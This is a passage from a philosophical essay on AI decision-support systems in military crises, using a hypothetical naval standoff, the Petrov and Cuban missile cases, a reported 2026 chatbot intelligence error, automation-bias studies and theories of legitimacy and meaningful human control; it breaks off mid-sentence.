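The second premise requires A to count errors, and not all errors are equally serious. Suppose that in 1,000 days the model raises ten false alarms and misses no attack, while A's officers raise two false alarms and miss one attack. The officers have made three errors and the model ten, but A could lose its fleet to a missed attack, and a false alarm could start a war. To say which record is better, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. Engineers make that decision, perhaps without noticing, when they set the model's threshold. Lazar observes that designing such systems involves many value judgements, and that people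 who consider only the results overlook them.

Some alarms cannot be scored as true or false, because A's response may have prevented the attack. Lazar describes a similar problem in the courts. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts a new offence, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, which suggests that a government could reasonably choose the same way. Lazar answers that the choice is reasonable in medicine because researchers can test the treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. A's commander may well trust the people who built A's model and share their aims, but cannot run trials of war, and B's sailors have none of these three assurances.

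Tests can also leave out the best alternative. Engineers would probably compare the model with officers who see the same data and must answer at once, but in the standoff, A could also wait until the evening or telephone B. Calling B may work better than using the model, even if the model outperforms tired officers in the test.

### A probability and a particular target

Even if A's model passed every test, a probability alone may not justify using force against a particular ship. Philosophers of law have long discussed a version of this problem. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten bought tickets. John was there, so it is 99% likely he got in without paying. Most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence alone, though they would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if videos were wrong 1% of the time.

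The other standard case involves a bus that causes an accident. If a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court may find the company liable. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts usually will not find it liable. But in 1980 a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

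In the standoff, suppose A knows that 95 of the 100 fishing boats in one of B's harbours carry mines. May A sink the next boat that comes out? Now suppose A knows nothing about the harbour, but has a photograph that makes it 95% likely that this boat has mines on its deck. The probability is the same, but the photograph seems a better reason to fire.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal. If there are mines on the deck, they cause the photograph to look as it does, whereas the cargo of this boat does not explain the figure for the harbour. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and propose a test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If the boat had carried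 no mines, the photograph would probably have looked different and A would not have believed there were mines aboard, whereas the harbour figure would have been almost the same and A would still have believed it.

This test helps to judge what a model's output is worth. A score based on the boat's deck may be sensitive, but a score based on its home port and its owner's relatives mostly isn't, even if both are 0.95. The frequent changes of address that may have counted against people in Gaza are evidence of the second kind. A second alarm caused by A's own patrols also fails the test, because the model would have raised it even if B had been planning nothing.

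The obvious reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. A witness who is right 70% of the time will be wrong about 30 buses in 100, and so will a guess based on the market share. Enoch and colleagues largely agree. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children. One convicts only on evidence that can give the court knowledge. The other also accepts other evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, their later paper, returns to this charge of "knowledge-fetishism". If they are right, A should not prefer the photograph simply because it gives better knowledge.

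Enoch and colleagues give a different reason for courts to hesitate, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. Punishing people on statistics removes their incentive to obey the law. If courts convict on attendance figures, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well not buy one.

The same reasoning applies with more force to deterrence. A's threat to sink minelayers deters only if boats without mines are safe. If A fires because of the harbour figure, a fisherman who refuses to carry mines runs the same risk as one who agrees. Likewise, if A's model would recommend the highest readiness level because of B's past conduct or type of government, whatever B did this week, B's government gains nothing by holding back. This is a good reason to require evidence about what B is doing, and it doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge.

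This answer is incomplete because, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, incentives are often more complicated. If B expects more crises and knows that A's model uses B's record, B has some reason to keep that record clean. A captain, unlike a court judging a past event, may also lose the ship by waiting for individual evidence. The requirement for individual evidence is strongest when there is a safer way to get it, such as stopping the boat and searching it.

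### Whether power has to give reasons

Some critics would object to A's model even if its record were perfect, because the people subject to its decisions could not understand them. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find a book without it. A planner who receives a ranked list of targets may be in a similar position.

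Danaher thinks people subject to coercion should be able to examine the factors behind a decision, not just know the system's general purpose. Three things make this difficult: official and commercial secrecy, machine learning that even programmers cannot interpret, and the way new algorithms are built on top of old ones. In the standoff it is harder still, because A's recommendation depends on what B's software did yesterday, and nobody in A has seen that software.

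But Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which can produce better results and might, with care, be less biased than officials. Human review is not an easy solution, because only a few experts could do it and everyone else would have to defer to them. Danaher favours a mixed view on which both results and procedures count. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to a witness if it led to more accurate verdicts, while someone who cared only about procedure might accept a disastrous decision because everyone had their say.

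*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that Danaher's argument oversimplifies. It holds that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only through the resulting violations of people's rights and of obligations towards them. This seems right for a sonar classifier, which can be opaque to its users without anyone being wronged. But someone must still be able to discover whether a violation has occurred.

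Lazar argues that power that governs people must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those in charge are using it properly and have the right to use it. Suppose a town secretly appoints 100 residents to fine people for dropping litter and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, you can't tell this person from an impostor. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give these residents authority.

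The publicity requirement does not demand a technical account of every model. The public, or its representatives, need to know:

- which rules the system applied and on what evidence;
- whether a small change in the data would have reversed the answer;
- what each person involved did, and who authorised them to do it.

Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the scheme averaged people's incomes, which the government had no right to do. Knowing that rule was enough to expose the problem.

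Sceptics reply that people cannot really explain their own decisions either. Lazar answers that an institution can show which procedure it followed and what evidence it used without knowing what anyone was thinking. A's admiral may not know exactly why a report seemed alarming, but A can keep the report and a record of who approved the response.

Armed forces cannot publish all this. Lazar says they owe explanations to their own country's representatives, in a secure setting, and not to the adversary. In the standoff, a parliamentary committee in A could examine the model in private. The model's error rates would be only part of the explanation, because the committee could not learn from a figure of 99% who had set the threshold, or that the model relied on counting fuel trucks.

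Lazar also compares a community that follows opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. Even if the decisions happen to turn out well, this person is less self-governing than someone who understands why they were right. Voters in A might care little about this if the alternative were losing a war. But Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which leaves room for a compromise. A could explain the system's rules to the committee before a crisis and account for particular decisions afterwards, without having to explain anything while a missile was in the air.

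### An outcome neither government authorised

The parliaments of A and B may each have approved their own country's system, and both commanders may have followed their rules. If readiness then climbs on both sides until the ships open fire, neither government has authorised the battle, even though each authorised its own steps towards it.

People sometimes have reason to accept outcomes that nobody chose. No one sets the price of wheat, for example, but farmers and bakers can accept it because they trade under common rules and may refuse a bad offer. A and B have not agreed on any rules for their exchange, and neither can simply withdraw from it.

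The argument from performance fails here even with better testing, because an error rate describes one system and the battle results from the interaction of two. Suppose A's model always recommends the best reply for A, given what B is doing, and B's model does the same for B. On Raz's theory, each commander has a reason to follow the model. But the best reply to a frightened opponent may frighten it further, so they could still end up in a war that both governments badly wanted to avoid. Both premises could be true of each system, and neither population would have a reason to accept the result.

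The people of B never authorised A's system, but they never authorised A's admirals either, and no state asks its enemy for permission to defend itself. Lazar's demand for authorisation concerns power within a political community, and A does not govern B. B's people can still reasonably demand that A have a good enough reason to use force and not harm them needlessly. A's statistics are poor evidence that A meets this demand, because they usually measure what matters to A. If A sinks an innocent trawler, its engineers may record one false positive, the same as they would for a false alarm that only wasted a patrol.

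A may still have a practical reason to explain itself to B. Lazar is right that explaining a targeting decision to an adversary would usually defeat the decision's purpose. But if A tells B that it sent extra patrols because B had recalled its sailors, B can reply that the recall was for an exercise it planned months ago.

### Settling the dispute by forecast

Since the problem is that neither side authorised the outcome, A and B might agree in advance to let one trusted system decide. In "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, two planets have fought a war by computer for centuries. The computers simulate attacks and calculate who would have died, and those people then report to chambers that kill them, while the cities stay intact. A and B could improve on this by having a system they both trust forecast who would win a war, then settling the dispute by that forecast without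 anybody dying.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and wealth, under very broad conditions there is some peaceful settlement that both states would prefer to fighting. He asks why they sometimes fail to reach it.

Suppose the disputed waters are worth 100 to each side. A has a 60% chance of winning them in a war, which would cost A 10 and B 15.

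| | A can expect | B can expect |
|---|---|---|
| War | 60 − 10 = 50 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Division in proportion to the forecast | 60 | 40 |
| Likely winner takes everything | 100 | 0 |

Any division that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both states than war. In general, if *p* is A's expected share from fighting, *c* is A's cost and *d* is B's, the range of such divisions runs from *p − c* to *p + d*. This range exists whenever war is costly, as long as the states can divide what they are fighting over and do not enjoy taking risks.

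A settlement based on a forecast therefore has to divide the waters between the two sides. If A took everything because it would probably win, B would get nothing and could expect 25 by fighting. A lottery with a 60% chance for A would be fair in advance, but the loser would also get nothing and be tempted to fight.

Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational states miss such bargains. The first is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B puts A's chance at 40%. A will then demand at least 70, and B will offer at most 55. If both sides believed the same forecast, this gap would close, which is the best argument for the scheme.

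But the system would need information that the two states hide. B would want to exaggerate its readiness to bear losses, because this would raise its share. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't measure how many deaths a government would tolerate. B might also conceal a new type of submarine. Revealing it would raise B's share too, but A could then find a way to counter it.

The second reason is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. If B will have better missiles in three years, it cannot credibly promise not to demand a new forecast then, so A may prefer to fight now, while it is still likely to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to states racing to build AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one side succeeds.

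The forecaster would also have trouble earning the trust it needs. If both states always accepted its answers, there would be no wars to check them against. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If that is right, a good forecaster might make wars rarer, but nobody could identify the wars it had prevented.

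A settlement based on a forecast that both governments trusted might be better than war for everyone and still be unjust, because the forecast would leave out who had the better claim to the waters. A would receive 60% of them because it had more ships, and B's fishermen would lose grounds that their families had used for generations. Both states would also have an incentive to buy whatever weapons the system rated most highly.

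### What prior consent would add

If the two governments signed a treaty to accept the forecast, they would be bound by a procedure they had chosen. B's government might dislike the result, but it could not complain that A had imposed it. A low error rate could not rule out that complaint, because it would not show that B had agreed to anything.

Lazar's comparison of authorisation with consent suggests that such a treaty would require both governments to understand what they were accepting, including what the system could not measure. The agreement would have to be public enough for officials on both sides to know which decisions it covered. Each government would also have to be able to withdraw, since consent that nobody can take back may no longer be current.

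This last condition conflicts with Fearon's analysis. A treaty that either state can leave whenever it dislikes a forecast does not solve the commitment problem, but if neither can ever withdraw, their consent gradually loses its force. A notice period would partly solve this. If a state had to give six months' warning before leaving, it could reconsider in calm times but could not lawfully abandon the agreement in the middle of a crisis. The notice period could not physically stop a government that had decided to fight.

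Governments also consent on behalf of people who may be harmed without having had a say. Neutral states that fish in the disputed waters would not be parties to the treaty. Lazar raises a similar problem about personal data, where one person's consent can expose others who never agreed. Lazar argues that people lack the authority to accept such harms for others.

A more modest treaty could regulate the exchange and leave the dispute to diplomacy. A and B could agree that neither would go above a certain readiness level on a system's recommendation until their commanders had spoken to each other. B could sign this without revealing its submarines or trusting A's model. Both governments would then have authorised at least the rules under which their systems interact.

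## What human deliberation adds, and what happens when time runs out

A rule that A's and B's commanders must speak to each other before readiness rises helps only if the conversation can change what they do. In the standoff, a person on each side already approves every step, and the fleets still move closer to battle. Whether having a person in the chain helps therefore depends on what that person does.

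### Deliberation and approval

To deliberate is to weigh an act while one can still decide against it. In a crisis, deliberation has four functions:

- It checks the evidence. A's commander asks where the model's estimate came from and whether anything independent supports it.
- It asks whether the aim is worth the risk. Even if B is preparing to attack, the disputed waters may not be worth a war.
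- It considers how the other side will read the act. B may take A's precaution for a threat.
- It allows delay. New evidence can arrive, or B can explain itself, while A is still making up its mind.

Approval is only the formal act that lets a recommendation go ahead. A commander can approve after a night of argument or after a glance, and the record will look the same. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was approving them, but had little time for anything on this list.

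Careful review and routine approval are hard to tell apart from outside. If A's commander has approved the model's last 100 recommendations, the model may have been right every time, or the commander may have stopped reading them. A could test this in exercises by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice. A commander who catches 18 of 20 planted errors is at least checking the evidence.

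### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were unusually bad because earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

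Petrov knew the satellite system was new, and he had reason to doubt it. Ground radars showed nothing, though this was weak evidence so early in a missile's flight. The satellites could only detect launches, but Petrov could also consider what the Americans would be trying to achieve. A surprise attack would probably begin with hundreds of missiles, to destroy the Soviet forces before they could respond, so five made no sense.

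Stanislav Petrov reported the satellite warning as a malfunction, although he later said he had been far from certain. The radars would soon show if he was wrong, whereas Soviet leaders might act on a false report of an attack before anyone could correct it. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

The leadership, not Petrov, had to decide whether anything was worth a war. Officers above him also had their own checks, so an alarm from him might not have led to a launch. His case is good evidence that one informed person can stop a machine's error early, but weaker evidence about how a government should choose between several dangerous options.

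### Thirteen days over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence of that, because the leaders had more time. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Most of the advisers he gathered that day leaned towards an air strike. By the end of the week, he had chosen a naval blockade instead.

When the group examined the evidence, it learned that the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, so a strike might leave some that could still fire. But the advisers never discovered that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons. An invasion might have met a nuclear response that nobody in the room had considered. Deliberation still led the group to a choice that was easier to reverse, which made their mistakes about the Soviet forces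 matter less.

On 27 October, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think this a fair trade, and he secretly agreed because the missiles were not worth a war. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, considered how Khrushchev would see the choice and argued that Khrushchev could back down if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy publicly offered a promise not to invade.

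That same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. American plans called for an attack on the missile site in response, but Kennedy waited. It later emerged that local commanders had fired without Moscow's permission, so an immediate American strike would have been retaliation for something Khrushchev had not ordered.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the time to argue and disagree had been essential. But having time does not guarantee a good decision. Eighteen months before the missile crisis, the president and several of the same advisers had approved the disastrous landing at the Bay of Pigs after weeks of meetings. In 1914, European governments had more than a month between the assassination in Sarajevo and the general war. Deliberation can also go badly when nobody wants to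 contradict the leader, and in 1962 the president sometimes stayed away so that his advisers would speak more freely.

Careful thought in Washington did not protect every ship at sea either. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine's crew had apparently never heard of it. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. Other accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing it.

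### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case in which deliberation nearly came too late. In the spring of 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, American commands received a report about a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. It claimed that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

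Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how a chatbot produced the claim. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had obtained intelligence about the ship's manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

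Four sources told CNN that US forces moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

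The account rests on those four unnamed sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, had not replied to the news agency AFP when The Straits Times carried AFP's story. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Boarding the ship would have angered Beijing, but a fight would have required further decisions on both sides.

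If the account is right, the evidence check failed at the analyst's desk and again as the report moved up the chain. The second failure is easier to understand, because a standard format usually means that a trained person has weighed the sources, and the AI reproduced the format without doing so. The Maritime Executive adds that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached commanders. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output.

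The delay worked partly by accident, because getting aircraft into the air and a boarding party ready took time, and somebody used that time to recheck the evidence. None of the published accounts mentions whether anyone asked how China would interpret the boarding or whether stopping the cargo was worth the risk, questions that would have mattered even if the chatbot had been right.

The evidence does not show that late checks are reliable. A false report that led to an attack on the wrong building might never be discovered, and one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Senior officers also give more attention to an operation against a Chinese ship than to one of about 340 targets in a day.

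A second opinion might not have helped if it came from similar software. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article which warns that American agencies may all come to rely on the same underlying models, so several matching assessments would count as only one. The article also describes how President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound that US forces later raided. Its author imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7%. Obama would have received a more precise answer, but he would not have known that his advisers disagreed, or why.

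### How people respond to a machine's advice

News reports give two plausible explanations for why the analyst did not notice the error, though both are impressions. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that, according to several of CNN's sources, younger analysts trust AI tools with too little scrutiny. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, says officials also blame pressure to produce reports faster.

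Psychologists have studied the general problem as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for other evidence. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a real danger because no alarm sounded.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

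In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in the technology. But greater reliance on advice isn't necessarily overconfidence, since changing an answer is a good idea when the advice is right. The estimate for people with the most knowledge and experience also rests on few respondents, since only 25 answered both of the study's factual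 questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first experiment. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, civilians gave in to wrong AI advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

Both figures probably understate the danger. They appear to include rounds in which people had already answered wrongly and the AI agreed, so the advice could not mislead them further. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right and cadets 77%. If each group did as well in the main rounds as in practice, wrong advice made civilians abandon a correct answer about a third of the time, and cadets about a ninth.

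The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets were relying on a record that had no bearing on the aircraft in front of them. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in an ordinary job. But A's commander would make the same mistake as the cadets by trusting a model's peacetime tests after B had changed its behaviour.

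Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were American students tested in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022. Nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment also could not detect cases where people missed a danger because the AI raised no alarm, which might be the more serious error in a crisis. The paper cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, each improvement to A's model could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

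People may be more tempted to rely on a chatbot than on a label reading "hostile". Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which users of language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. People in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's manifest may have no answer of his own to compare with the chatbot's. Armed forces could require analysts to write down a judgement first, which would take a few minutes.

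### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not reach the battery, and the crew fired.

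The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay would therefore probably have corrected an error that the crew lacked the training and information to correct themselves.

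On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was reporting a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer in charge ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officer wanted only to prepare and did not realise that no further approval was needed to fire. The system was in automatic firing mode, so the battery launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

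Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, and note that established practice favoured the automated settings. The operators' organisation had therefore taught them automation bias, so it was only partly a personal weakness.

### A's time budget

How much deliberation A's commander can manage depends on what remains of the warning time after several unavoidable tasks:

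time to decide = warning time − verification − consultation − transmission.

Verification means checking the alarm against another source. Consultation means reaching the people whose agreement the commander needs. Transmission is the time an order takes to reach the ships and have an effect. The remaining time is for thinking about the aim, considering how B will read the response, or waiting. The figures below are invented.

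| What A's model reports | Warning time | Verification | Consultation | Transmission | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's ships gathering outside their harbour | 24 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| B's aircraft approaching A's fleet | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A missile in flight | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | −2 minutes |

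A negative result means that A has to drop a step. If A's commander skips consultation, two minutes remain. If A's staff verify the alarm while the commander consults, 20 minutes remain in the aircraft case instead of five, but still none in the missile case.

A model that cut the time needed to verify an aircraft from 15 minutes to five would give the commander ten more minutes to deliberate, but superiors who saw the faster process might demand a faster answer. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the main delay was in transmitting messages. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, and at the end of the crisis Moscow announced its decision to withdraw the missiles on the radio, partly to save time. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year.

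A can also lengthen the warning time. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so if A keeps its fleet 150 kilometres further back, the commander gains ten minutes. Ships that can survive a first hit help even more, because the commander no longer has to decide before the missile lands. A's deadline therefore depends partly on which ships it has bought and where it has stationed them.

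When there is no time to deliberate, A has to rely on deliberation it did earlier. It could let its ships shoot down an incoming missile at once but leave any decision to fire on the ship that launched it to the commander, since firing back may start the war and shooting down a real missile kills nobody. But permission to shoot down missiles at once would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery mistook the aircraft for a missile. Officers writing rules in peacetime also don't have the evidence that will be available on the day, and B's engineers may have found a way to exploit those rules.

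### Human error and the cost of waiting

People made these mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993, American intelligence concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Kahn and colleagues point out that in 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. The strike on the school in Minab may be another example. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people rather than AI.

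This is a good objection to keeping AI out of headquarters altogether, because a sonar classifier that catches a tired operator's error may save a ship. It is a weaker objection to deliberation, because people who deliberate can use the machine as one source among several. The *Yinhe* error lasted for weeks, long enough for the two governments to arrange an inspection. The chatbot's error put aircraft in the air before anyone examined it, which is roughly what one of CNN's sources meant by saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

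Deliberation also needs trained people, and a policy that requires human review does little if none are available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he says that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

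Waiting can also get people killed. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The frigate fired nothing in its own defence, and 37 sailors died.

Whether it is better to fire or wait depends on the chance that the threat is real. Suppose one of B's ships approaches one of A's, each carries 200 people, and a ship that is fired on loses everyone aboard. Firing first would save A's crew from an attack. If there is a 9% chance that B's ship is about to attack, firing kills an average of 182 people who posed no threat, while waiting leads to an average of 18 deaths among A's crew. If the chance is 67%, firing kills an average of 66 people who posed no threat, while waiting leads to an average of 134 deaths among A's crew, so waiting looks worse. This leaves out the war that might follow either mistake. It also assumes that A's captain can only fire or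 do nothing. Often the captain can make waiting safer by turning away, calling the other ship by radio or preparing to shoot down a missile, and much of the skill in a crisis lies in finding such options.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. Such control requires that people understand a system's use of force and be able to influence it, and pressing a button to approve each attack is not enough.

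The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A minesweeping drone that stops for a swimmer, as its designers intended, meets this condition even if nobody is watching. The Patriot battery that fired on the Tornado did not meet it, because its crew wanted to shoot at hostile missiles and the system could not distinguish one from a friendly aircraft.

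The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An officer who approves targets without knowing how the software ranks them does not meet this condition.

A person in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Critics can fairly say that the conditions are hard to measure, since people have many conflicting reasons. A's government wants to protect its fleet and avoid a war, and a system may respond much better to the first reason than to the second.

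### Why control on each side does not add up

Suppose both systems in the standoff meet both conditions: each side's model responds to that side's reasons, and each side's commander understands the model and answers for what it does. Both fleets can still raise their readiness until one side fires.

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can have the same difficulty. Both step aside in the same direction and block each other again. Although each fully controls their own movements, whether they get past depends on what they both do.

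With response factors of 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, each round multiplies the size of the steps by the product of the two factors, 1.08. If only A's commander weakens A's responses by 5%, the product is 0.855 × 1.2, or about 1.03, and the steps still grow. The result is the same if only B's commander weakens B's responses by 5% (0.9 × 1.14). If both do, the product is 0.855 × 1.14, or about 0.97, and the steps shrink. A 5% reduction therefore ends the spiral only if both commanders order it, and neither can order it for the other side.

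Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about single systems and the people around them. If their two conditions apply to the exchange as a whole, the exchange fails both. Both governments want to avoid a war, but the exchange doesn't respond to that shared reason, because each model receives data only about the other side's ships. And no one understands both systems well enough to foresee what they will do together.

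Either side could still end the spiral alone by weakening its own responses far enough. But because A does not know B's factor, A's commander does not know how to do this safely.

Governments have never fully controlled their crises, but Kennedy and Khrushchev gained some joint control over the Cuban missile crisis by writing to each other. Khrushchev learned that Kennedy would promise not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy learned what Khrushchev needed to withdraw. Neither could have learned this from the readiness level of the other's fleet. If A and B want the weaker responses that would calm the exchange, their commanders have to agree on them while there is still time to talk, and then each side has to make sure its own system follows the agreement.

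## Accountability when nobody chose the outcome

Suppose the two commanders do not reach that agreement in time, and by the tenth night both fleets are at their highest readiness level. A's rules allow a captain to fire on any ship that comes within five kilometres and ignores a radio warning. B's rules require its patrol ships to shadow A's frigates and keep radio silence. One of B's patrol ships closes to four kilometres and does not answer the radio warning, so an A frigate sinks it, killing 40 sailors. Both systems met their specifications, and everyone followed procedure. Who is accountable for the deaths?

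### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an inspector or a superior officer. If A's navy publishes its own account of the sinking but takes no questions, it has provided information without being held to account.

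People often confuse accountability with three other things:

- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to an outcome. The clerk who scheduled B's exercise months ago helped to cause the sinking, because the recall of sailors set off A's first alarm. Nobody would hold this against the clerk.
- **Blame** is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly. It normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently.
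- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a company whose careful employee had an accident.

These can occur separately. A's captain could answer every question at an inquiry and receive no blame. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that USS *Vincennes* had shot down. It did not accept legal liability, and the settlement ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice before the court had ruled on the shooting.

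### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no person meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), with an argument about machines that learn:

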